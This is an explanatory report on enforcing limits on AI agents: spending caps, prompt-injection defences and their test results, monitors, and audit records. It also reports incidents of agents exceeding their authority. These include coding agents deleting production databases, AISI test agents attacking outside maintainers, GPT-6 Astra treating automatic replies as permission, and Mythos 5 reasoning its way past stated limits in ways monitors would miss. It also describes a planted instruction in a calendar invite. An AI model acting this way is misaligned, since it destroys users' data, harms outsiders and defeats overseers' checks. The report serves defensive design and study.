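If a shop sells forty of a kettle a day, a £2 price cut uses £80 of this allowance. This estimate is rough, since a very cheap kettle will sell faster than usual. The limit has to include earlier cuts that are still in force. Otherwise, the agent could make a further £500 of cuts each day, and the shop would lose £500 on the first day, £1,000 on the second and £1,500 on the third.

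*Agentic Security* points out that a cap on each call, a cap on a whole session and a limit on the number of steps measure different things, so none can replace the others. It also matters whether the check comes before or after the action. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a cost breaker that ends an agent's session once spending passes a threshold, for example $0.10. The breaker stops later calls, but not the one that crosses the threshold. The retailer can estimate the cost of a price cut in advance, so it can include that cost in the total before deciding whether to allow the cut.

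Some systems also tell the agent how much of its budget remains. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls this soft enforcement and combines it with a hard stop. The information may help the agent plan, but only the hard stop enforces the limit.

### Two requests at the same moment

A correct cumulative limit can still fail if requests arrive together. Suppose that the agent has used £400 of the £500 allowance. One copy of the agent asks for a cut on the kettle that would use £80, and another asks for a cut on a pan that would use £70:

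| Moment | Kettle request | Pan request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The enforcement point reads that £100 remains | The enforcement point reads that £100 remains |
| 2 | £80 is within £100, so the request passes | £70 is within £100, so the request passes |
| 3 | The kettle's price changes | The pan's price changes |

The cuts now use £550. Both calculations were right, but each ignored the other request. The solution is to check the allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. In a database, that step for the kettle might be:

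```sql
UPDATE allowance
SET remaining = remaining - 80
WHERE owner = 'pricing-manager' AND remaining >= 80;
```

The database applies competing updates to this row one at a time. If the kettle's request comes first, it reserves £80 and leaves £20. The database then finds too little for the pan and changes nothing, so the enforcement point refuses the second cut.

Blackburn and colleagues include this step in their protocol. In their example, an agent has $5,000 left of its monthly limit when two $4,000 payments arrive at once. The protocol reserves money for one and rejects the other. It issues a credential only after reserving the money, and the credential works once, for that exact payment. If a payment needs a person's approval, the protocol reserves the money before sending the approval request, so another payment can't use it while the person decides.

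The reservation has to last until the outcome is clear. If the price change succeeds, it becomes part of the total, and if it fails, the retailer can release the reservation. If the pricing system doesn't respond, the enforcement point can't determine whether the change succeeded. Blackburn and colleagues treat this as an unknown result and require the system to check what happened before it tries again. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the general problem as preserving the meaning of a decision from the check until the action takes effect.

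ChainIT has a commercial interest in the protocol, and the paper presents a design without test results. But ticket sellers have long used reservations to avoid selling the same seat twice, so the retailer can adopt reservations without the rest of the protocol.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 essay by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code. A user told the compiler to write its output to the company's billing file, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was acting for the user but using authority the company had given it.

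Prompt injection works in the same way. A customer has no right to set prices, but if the agent takes a sentence in her complaint as an order to cut the kettle's price, it makes the change using authority the pricing manager gave it. The pricing system receives a valid request from a known agent. Surapani and colleagues add that the harm from an injection depends on the authority the agent has at that moment, not on how clever the text is.

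The compiler received the file name in a place meant for file names, but a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. It may also follow a sentence on one occasion and ignore the same sentence on another.

Surapani and colleagues use an example to show how an enforcement point works. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent proposes one call to look up the salary and then another to send the email. The enforcement point blocks both calls because the user's task covers only reading the calendar and the calls were prompted by an untrusted source, so it doesn't need to recognise the invitation as an attack.

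Where the check happens affects the result. A check at the email system might receive only a valid credential and an outside address, so it would have to either block every outside email or allow this one.

A narrow task protects the retailer's agent less, because the agent's job includes both reading complaints from strangers and correcting prices. An email can often lead to a legitimate price change, so the retailer also needs to control how much influence an email can have.

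### Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

Some defences search the text for suspicious passages, and others mark outside material so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. These defences stop many attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording the message until a version gets through.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that restricts what outside text can change. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone. For an emailed price complaint, these might be to find the product, compare its two prices and prepare a correction. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only the values that the steps need, such as the product number. Ordinary software runs the steps and tracks where each value came from. The email may supply a wrong product number, but it can't add a step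 that exports the customer list.

Other systems control the calls as the agent works. *CARI* (2026) gives a short survey of them. FIDES attaches security labels to data as they move through the agent, and applies rules that take the labels into account. Progent lets a company write rules about which tools an agent may use. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) goes further by recording which messages, tool results and approvals influenced a proposed call. With such a record, the pricing manager could add another rule:

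```text
ASK     if a customer's message influenced the request
```

This rule would stop a customer's email from changing a price by itself, but it would also send every genuine price complaint to the manager, even if the correction were only a few pence.

### What the tests found

Most of these systems have published results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) explains the usual measures: how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attack succeeds.

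In the 2025 paper on CaMeL, the system completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an agent without a defence completed 84%.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that supply false data instead of false instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% with CaMeL's separation of steps from data. Adding CaMeL's rules about where data may go reduced the rate only to 23.1%. When the second model extracted values from untrusted data, the software lost the data's labels, so it didn't treat those values as untrusted when applying the rules.

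A developer can fix that fault, but an agent can follow the right steps using false values. If a customer falsely writes that the kettle's advertised price was £20, the agent may follow every step correctly and still propose the wrong price. The enforcement point should compare the proposed price with the one on the product page.

Filters can interfere more with an agent's work. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested several with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. On tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub, the agent completed 65% without a defence, 30% with a filter called PIGuard and 5% with one from ProtectAI. But PIGuard didn't reduce the number of shopping tasks completed. It stopped every fixed attack in the GitHub tasks but let through 11.7% of the attacks that AutoDojo generated. *CARI* also warns that a defence may work against fixed attacks and fail when attackers adapt to it.

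These figures don't show which defence is best, since the models, tasks and attacks differ. Even for one undefended model, *NOMOS* found that attacks succeeded between 7% and 70% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost never report how often a defence refuses legitimate requests, and that a system that refuses everything would score perfectly against attacks.

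The retailer can measure wrongful refusals by running last month's legitimate requests through a new rule before switching it on. If 396 of its 400 daily requests are legitimate and the rule blocks 5% of those, staff will have to handle about 20 wrongly blocked requests a day.

### Rules or a second model?

Fixed rules are fast and predictable. The gate in *NOMOS* decides in microseconds. *NOMOS* compares it with a rebuilt version of PolicyGuard, an earlier system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each call that would change something. PolicyGuard's checks made the simulations take 74% longer on average. The pricing manager can also test a fixed rule with any price and get the same answer whenever she repeats the test.

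The argument for using a model is that rules can't easily judge purpose. Kaul and colleagues give the example of a refund that is within the agent's limit but may still need the customer's consent or a manager's decision. A company can write a rule for each condition, but only if it anticipates the condition. A model that reads the case might notice that the customer wanted a replacement rather than a refund.

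Someone also has to maintain the rules, and *NOMOS* notes that writing every rule by hand moves the bottleneck to the person who writes them. *NOMOS* instead turns a written policy into rules before the agent runs, checks them, and enforces the ones that pass. Enforcement doesn't call a model, which avoids a delay each time the agent acts, but an ambiguous sentence in the policy could become a precise rule that is wrong every time.

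A model that checks calls can make mistakes too, and it may read the same hostile email as the agent. The error rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code's checking model are low enough to use it as a second check, but not as the only barrier between an agent and the order history.

The two methods work well together if the model can only make a decision stricter. The rules first return "allow", "ask" or "refuse". A checking model may then change "allow" to "ask", but never "ask" to "allow". An attacker who deceives the checking model still can't do anything the rules forbid, and reviewing a request flagged by mistake takes the pricing manager a few minutes. If the rules allow 380 requests a day and the model wrongly flags 0.4% of them, as Anthropic's did with ordinary actions, she has one or two extra requests to review each day.

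Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that a company can use risk scores to decide which permitted calls need more scrutiny, but that the scores shouldn't replace firm prohibitions. They also warn against letting the agent's own model write its policy, because an attacker who can influence the model could then influence the agent's limits.

### Limiting the damage

Even a good enforcement point will sometimes allow a harmful call. A rule may contain a mistake, or someone may deceive an authorised person into approving the wrong change. The retailer should also limit the damage that harmful calls can do.

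The first precaution is to separate the test system from the live shop. The test agent should have credentials that work only on the test system, so that if it confuses the two databases, the live one rejects its request. Giving the databases different names is not enough. The test system should also use invented customers, because a copy of the real order history would be as sensitive as the original.

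A preview shows the effect of an action before it happens. If an engineer wants to delete twelve duplicate orders, the database can first count the orders that match the command. If the count were 48,000, she would know that something is wrong. The database, not the agent, should produce this count, and it should cancel the deletion if the count changes before the command runs.

Delaying an agent's actions gives people or software time to react, but does little good if neither examines the waiting actions. The retailer could make price changes take effect on the hour and have a program compare all the waiting changes five minutes earlier. The program might find that forty prices are about to fall by the same percentage, which no check on a single product would reveal.

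The retailer can already hide deleted records for thirty days before erasing them. If it does, the agent must not have permission to shorten that period or erase the hidden records itself. Backups should likewise be kept in a separate account that neither the agent nor the live database's administrator account can change. With daily backups, the retailer could still lose almost a day's orders. Staff should practise restoring a backup before they need one.

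The retailer also has to be able to stop an agent mid-task. Surapani and colleagues suggest a test in which a user gives an agent an hour to query a database but cancels the task after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has stored its credentials. The retailer also has to decide in advance what happens to a query already running when the user cancels.

To pass this test, the enforcement point has to check the grant at every call. It can save work by storing the answer for a short time, but the agent may then keep acting on a cancelled grant until the stored answer expires. If the enforcement point checks once a minute and the agent sends one email a second, the agent could send up to 60 more emails after cancellation. Blackburn and colleagues set a shorter maximum age for riskier payments and require a live check for a new payee or a large amount.

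Cancelling a task can leave it partly finished. If the manager stops the agent after 25 of a supplier's 60 price changes, the shop will show a mix of old and new prices. She can make the other 35 changes herself, or undo the first 25 because the system stores the old prices.

### The main gaps

In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues identify runtime enforcement and limits on combined information as the main unsolved problems. They compared ten families of methods, including roles, capability tokens and sandboxes, against seven requirements. Two of them rated each family on each requirement. The ratings cover only the published work they reviewed, so a company may have a better private system.

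Methods exist for enforcing an agent's limits at runtime, but companies have no standard way to deploy them. The review finds that Amazon's Bedrock Agents puts every call through a permission check, but the check ignores the rest of the workflow. The review recommends adding an independent enforcement point that checks a call's arguments and the steps that led to it. The retailer would have to build or buy one to apply its 5% rule.

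The review's second gap is in limiting what an agent learns by combining records. A counter and a reservation can enforce the £500 allowance because each cut has a value in pounds, but nobody has a comparable measure of what an agent learns this way. None of the ten families was rated above "partial" on this requirement, and all three example systems in the review failed it completely.

The retailer's cap of 500 order lookups a day is therefore a crude substitute. It makes copying the whole customer list much slower, but just two lookups may reveal that a customer has left her partner and where she now lives. The rule limiting the agent to the orders of the customer whose case is open doesn't help if both orders are hers. An enforcement point can still stop the agent from sending its conclusions to an outside address, but it may not recognise the same information in an ordinary reply.

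## What happened when agents exceeded their authority?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. Most of the details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while he was still trying to recover the data.

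### Nine seconds at PocketOS

By Crane's account, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While doing a routine task in the staging environment (a copy of the system that developers use for testing), it found a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

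The agent needed a token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He writes that he didn't know it could also delete volumes, and would never have stored it if he had known. The agent used the token to send Railway a request to delete the volume, which held the live data, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

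The agent was therefore using PocketOS's credentials for a purpose that nobody at the company had chosen. Railway's software handled the request as it would one from any PocketOS script.

The agent was subject to Cursor's written rules and to those PocketOS had added for the project. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Read literally, that rule didn't cover a request to Railway. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The rules were only text for the model to read. Software enforced only the requirement that the request include a valid token, which it did.

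Mahmoud Abdelwahab, whom Crane describes as Railway's head of solutions, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab answers that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. However, most of the narrower tokens he lists limit where a program may act without limiting which actions it may take there. A token created to change web addresses in the live project could presumably still have deleted that project's data.

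They agree that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion that a program requested directly took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

Abdelwahab also writes that Railway's built-in agent holds every destructive operation for a user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports losing a database and its disk after asking that agent to analyse a connection error. The customer later marked the thread as solved without explaining how, and nobody has independently confirmed the report.

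### How much data came back?

PocketOS ran on the three-month-old copy all weekend. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental firms couldn't find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars. Crane helped his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not customers set up their own. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the restoration appeared complete and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic seemed to have commented. But Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's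 Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says Railway restored the data within an hour but that a three-month gap remains.

Crane described the same gap before Railway found its backups, so later articles may have repeated his first post. A full or nearly full recovery seems more likely. Crane had been publicly furious with Railway and had contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to welcome a recovery that left out three months of bookings. Neither side has published a count of the restored records.

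### Deletions elsewhere, and an argument about blame

A similar case had occurred nine months earlier, in July 2025, when the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit and posting about it publicly. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, including records of about 1,200 executives. The agent was using access that Replit's platform had given it, and the freeze existed only as an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

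The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. At PocketOS, Railway's dashboard made the backups look unavailable when Railway still had copies elsewhere. The first report of permanent loss seems to have been wrong in both cases, so a business should attempt a restore, and ask its hosting company to attempt one, before rebuilding records by hand.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports two smaller cases. The law professor William Baude gave Claude a routine page-renumbering task and lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because Dropbox, his file storage service, had kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach. In the other case, Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had restricted it to a test copy. A Windows directory junction,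 which makes one folder appear inside another, led it from the copy into the real files. That restriction was an instruction too, and the agent could have been trying to follow it when it deleted the files.

Amazon and the *Financial Times* gave different causes for a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, the newspaper reported, from unnamed sources, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. It said the agent chose to delete the environment and create it again, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It said that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region, and that Kiro requests authorization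 by default. But the engineer's role had broader access than expected, and Amazon afterwards required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

In its reply, Amazon explains how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why the agent chose deletion as the way to make the change. A human engineer with the same excessive access might have chosen a less destructive method. The two accounts are compatible and differ mainly in emphasis, and Amazon has an obvious interest in where the emphasis falls because it sells Kiro.

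### Bad prices and an invented policy

An agent can also lose money without exceeding its authority. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with authority to choose stock and set prices. The agent gave discounts to employees who asked for them and sold some metal cubes for less than they had cost. Anthropic limited the agent's communication by giving it an email tool that reached only Andon Labs, but nothing enforced the written instruction to make a profit. The shop lost money, and nobody reversed the sales.

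In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop, and another agent acted as chief executive and decided on requests to be lenient with customers. It granted about eight times as many as it refused. The shop's finances improved, but Anthropic attributed much of this to better tools and to a procedure that made the shop agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive ran on the same kind of model as the agent it supervised, and seems to have had the same tendency to please.

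The *Wall Street Journal* then tried a version of the shop in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away. When a chief executive agent stepped in to stop this, the reporters produced forged board papers suspending its approval power, and both agents accepted them. The reporters had no authority over the business, but no software outside the agents checked who was entitled to change the rules.

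In April 2025, Cursor's support bot told a user about a company policy that did not exist. Users had found that logging in on one device logged them out on another, and one of them wrote to the company. The bot, which signed itself "Sam", replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Some customers said publicly that they were cancelling. The co-founder Michael Truell apologised, blamed the logouts on a change to login security and said the company had refunded the user. The bot had not used any customer's credentials or changed any record, but it had answered in the company's name, and nobody at Cursor had read the message before it went out. The company could therefore correct the statement only after customers had acted on it.

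### When outsiders bear the cost

A customer's agent can exceed its authority inside somebody else's system. In August 2026, the broadcaster ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency, repeated the report in an alert the next day. According to ASD (2026), the assistant did what its user asked, but in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and it could not undo the removal. ASD doesn't say whose login the assistant used. The gym evidently meant to limit advance bookings, but its system didn't stop the assistant from exceeding the limit.

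The person on the waiting list had no part in this. A user can check her own request and see that she has a place in the class without learning that somebody else has lost one. The directorate advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, especially where they may affect other users. This review helps only if the approval request includes the effect on the other customer.

An agent can also exceed its authority by opening a file without changing anything, and a backup can't reverse that disclosure. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files, but doesn't say what the agent's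 task was or how it got in.

### Three causes

Behind these cases lie three different failures, which can occur together. To tell them apart, an investigator can ask three questions:

- **Was the permission too broad?** It was if a credential limited to the task would have blocked the action.
- **Did the model misread its task?** It did if the action would have been acceptable had the model's beliefs about the request or its surroundings been true.
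- **Did it knowingly pass a stated limit?** It did if the limit was in its input and its reasoning at the time applied that limit correctly, but it acted anyway.

| Case | Permission too broad | Task or surroundings misread | Stated limit knowingly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes | Probably: the agent later wrote that it had taken the volume for a staging one | Unclear: the rule it quoted was about git |
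| Replit | Yes | Possible | Plausible, because the freeze was explicit |
| AWS | Yes, according to Amazon | Unclear | No such limit reported |
| Project Vend | No: the agent was entitled to set prices | Yes, when it believed false claims | No clear evidence |
| Cursor's support bot | Yes: its replies went out unread | Yes | No evidence |
| Gym booking | Yes: the system accepted a forbidden booking | Possible | Unclear |
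| Medicare files | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The first column has the most "yes" entries partly because an agent can only do what its access allows, so almost any harmful action can be traced to some permission the agent didn't need. "The access settings were wrong" is therefore a safe answer for a company to give, and usually a true one, but we learn nothing about the model from it.

The last column is the hardest to fill in because it depends on the model's reasoning before it acted, and the companies have published little of that. The reasoning matters because it affects which remedy is needed. Clearer wording or a preview of the affected records may prevent a misunderstanding, but if a model correctly identifies the limit and goes ahead anyway, an enforcement point has to stop it.

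### Why incident reports give no failure rate

It is tempting to count cases like these and conclude that agents are dangerous, or to note how few there are and conclude that they are safe. Neither works, because the number of public incidents depends on three quantities:

public incidents = agent tasks × failure rate × share of failures that become public.

No public source gives the number of tasks in which agents could have deleted something important or the share of failures that becomes public, and estimates of the failure rate depend heavily on both. Suppose that ten deletions by agents become public in a year. If agents carried out 10 million such tasks and one failure in ten became public, there were 100 failures, or one in 100,000 tasks. If they carried out a billion such tasks and half of the failures became public, there were 20 failures, or one in 50 million tasks. These estimates,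 based entirely on illustrative figures, differ by a factor of 500.

The published cases are also unrepresentative. A founder who loses his database has good reason to tell everyone, and his story gets attention because it is dramatic. A shop whose agent has set some prices slightly too low may never notice. Companies have little reason to announce that an enforcement point blocked a deletion, so the public record omits most near misses. Counting articles would also count some incidents more than once. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists three reports for the single deletion at PocketOS.

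Incident reports are still good evidence that agents can exceed their authority, and of how it happens. One deletion made with a misplaced token is reason enough for the retailer to search its files for tokens. To estimate how often agents exceed their limits, someone has to run them many times under known conditions and count all the runs, including those that go well.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, accidentally obtained one such count in July 2026. It was testing how well seven models could solve a difficult cyber security challenge inside an artificial network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity.

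In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but notes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

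Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. Two problems make these percentages less reliable. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible without going beyond its scope.

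Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI writes that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Willison was more surprised by the set-up than by the agents, and called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled classifiers. The set-up did make the actions possible, as he says, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the other models had the same access and none of them used it this way.

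### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then built a test of this behaviour that could not reach real people. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues gave OpenAI's models difficult cyber security challenges that allowed them to attack a particular network. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that others depend on. Internet access appeared to be available by chance, and most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The researchers recorded whether the agent targeted outsiders, such as the volunteers who maintain software the target used.

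The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times, for up to 200 turns per run. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, produced the results of every tool call, so no real internet or maintainer was involved. The classifiers were off, and GPT-6 Astra ran at its highest reasoning setting.

According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver harmful code, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, in none. Some runs ended while the agent was still struggling with an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

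The most useful result for a business is that adding one sentence to the instructions reduced unauthorised action against outside targets. The standard instructions listed the networks in scope but did not mention the rest of the internet, so the researchers added that anything not listed was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had most often exceeded its authority in early testing, runs with such action fell from 26 of 50 (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

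A clear limit is therefore worth writing. But a rate of 8% is far too high for an action that could ruin a company, and with only 49 runs, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%. The figure also does not apply directly to the retailer, because the researchers picked these scenarios for provoking the behaviour, and an agent answering questions about kettles does not face similar situations.

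In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, so the test software always replied that it should proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the agent treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked, and they attacked less often. A request for approval is therefore a poor sign of restraint unless the agent also waits for a real answer. If the retailer's host sends a similar message when the pricing manager is away, the agent may treat it as approval that she never gave.

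The agent's reasoning also contains the clearest examples of the third cause. Souly and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope. Its stated justifications included that the attack was harmless by design, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that no other route was left.

### What the simulation can't settle

A model that recognises a simulation may attack more readily because nobody can get hurt, or less readily because it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Souly and colleagues think such awareness may have caused some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and call it the main limitation of their results. They improved the simulation by letting the model running it correct its earlier mistakes, but GPT-6 Astra still found some. OpenAI's usual safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

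OpenAI reports almost the opposite result in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. It writes that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI is assessing its own product, but both findings can be true, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary use and worse when every permitted route has failed. AISI tested behaviour on near-impossible challenges after repeated failure, while OpenAI's tasks came from its employees' everyday use of a coding agent.

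An earlier AISI study also suggests that agents' behaviour depends heavily on the situation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The models could not reliably tell the simulated tasks from real use, so it is less likely that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

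The retailer would learn more from testing its own agent than from any of these figures. It could give the agent a complaint that no permitted action can resolve, leave a harmless fake token that appears to grant broad access in a file the agent can read, and count how often the agent tries to use the token.

### Mistaken, or unwilling to stop?

In the July incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real people it was targeting as simulated. If it was simply mistaken, the incident belongs under the second cause. AISI investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with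 simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the scope.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A real deployer would normally put such a limit in the main instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

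Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. The mismatch between the models' answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. A plain question about whether the maintainer was real produced a clear mismatch in only three models.

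Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reaches a convenient conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In other runs, the models never considered harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

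This behaviour falls between the second cause and the third. The model could apply the limit correctly when asked about it, but while working it either never considered the limit or gave a bad reason why it didn't apply. An investigator who relied on the agent's stated reasoning would probably conclude that the agent had honestly misunderstood the limit. Software that monitors that reasoning can make the same mistake. In a separate Anthropic incident, the monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

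## What records can show what an agent did and who allowed it?

An investigator who can't rely on an agent's stated reasoning has to work from records of what the agent did. Suppose the retailer's agent cut the kettle's price from £40 to £35 in July, and someone questions the change in October. A log entry that reads "price updated" would leave almost all of their questions unanswered. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

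### The fields to record

| Field | Question it answers | For the kettle (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Which software made the request? | Service agent, release 14, with its model and instructions |
| Person represented | Whose authority did it use? | The pricing manager |
| Grant | What had she allowed, and until when? | Grant 2207: price changes for this kettle, until 31 July |
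| Policy version | Which rules applied at the time? | Price rules, version 6 |
| Tool | What kind of action was it? | Set a price |
| Exact arguments | What precisely did the agent request? | Product 4471, £35 |
| Approval | Who approved those values? | The pricing manager, from £40 to £35 |
| Result | What actually changed? | The pricing system's confirmation: £40 to £35 |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | Request 13:20, approval 14:12, change 14:13 |
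| Linking identifier | Which entries in other systems belong to this action? | chg-9041, in every system's log |

If the log held the new price but not the old one, nobody could tell whether the cut was within the 20% limit, no matter how many other events the log contained. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that when a rule depends on a field the system never records, nobody can determine from the records whether an action followed the rule.

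An investigator also needs the rules as they stood when the agent acted. Suppose the agent could cut prices by up to 5% without approval in July, and the pricing manager has since raised that limit to 10%. An 8% cut made in July would comply with today's rules, but it needed her approval at the time. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) identifies each policy by a hash, a short code calculated from its text and version number, so a different text would not match the hash.

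The log should include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email and runs into a policy check. The agent then changes the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contained only the second attempt, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had sent an ordinary approved message or found a way around the policy.

An investigator also needs records of changes to the agent itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later call unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was in use, what its instructions and settings were, who approved its release, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. According to the paper, this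 information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads in many companies. The paper recommends keeping approvals and waivers in the same trail as the technical events. If the retailer did this, an investigator would find the pricing manager's approval of the nightly price program alongside the prices it set.

The enforcement point can write most of these fields when it decides on a call. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) argues for making a certificate at that moment rather than relying only on a record assembled afterwards. Nian and colleagues found that checking each call before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

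### Identity, delegation, authorization and execution

An accurate record may not prove the fact in question, because each record shows something different. A successful check of the agent's credential by the pricing system shows that the retailer's agent made the request. The grant shows that the pricing manager had delegated some price changes to the agent. The enforcement point's decision shows that this cut, from £40 to £35, satisfied the rules. Only the pricing system's history shows that the price changed.

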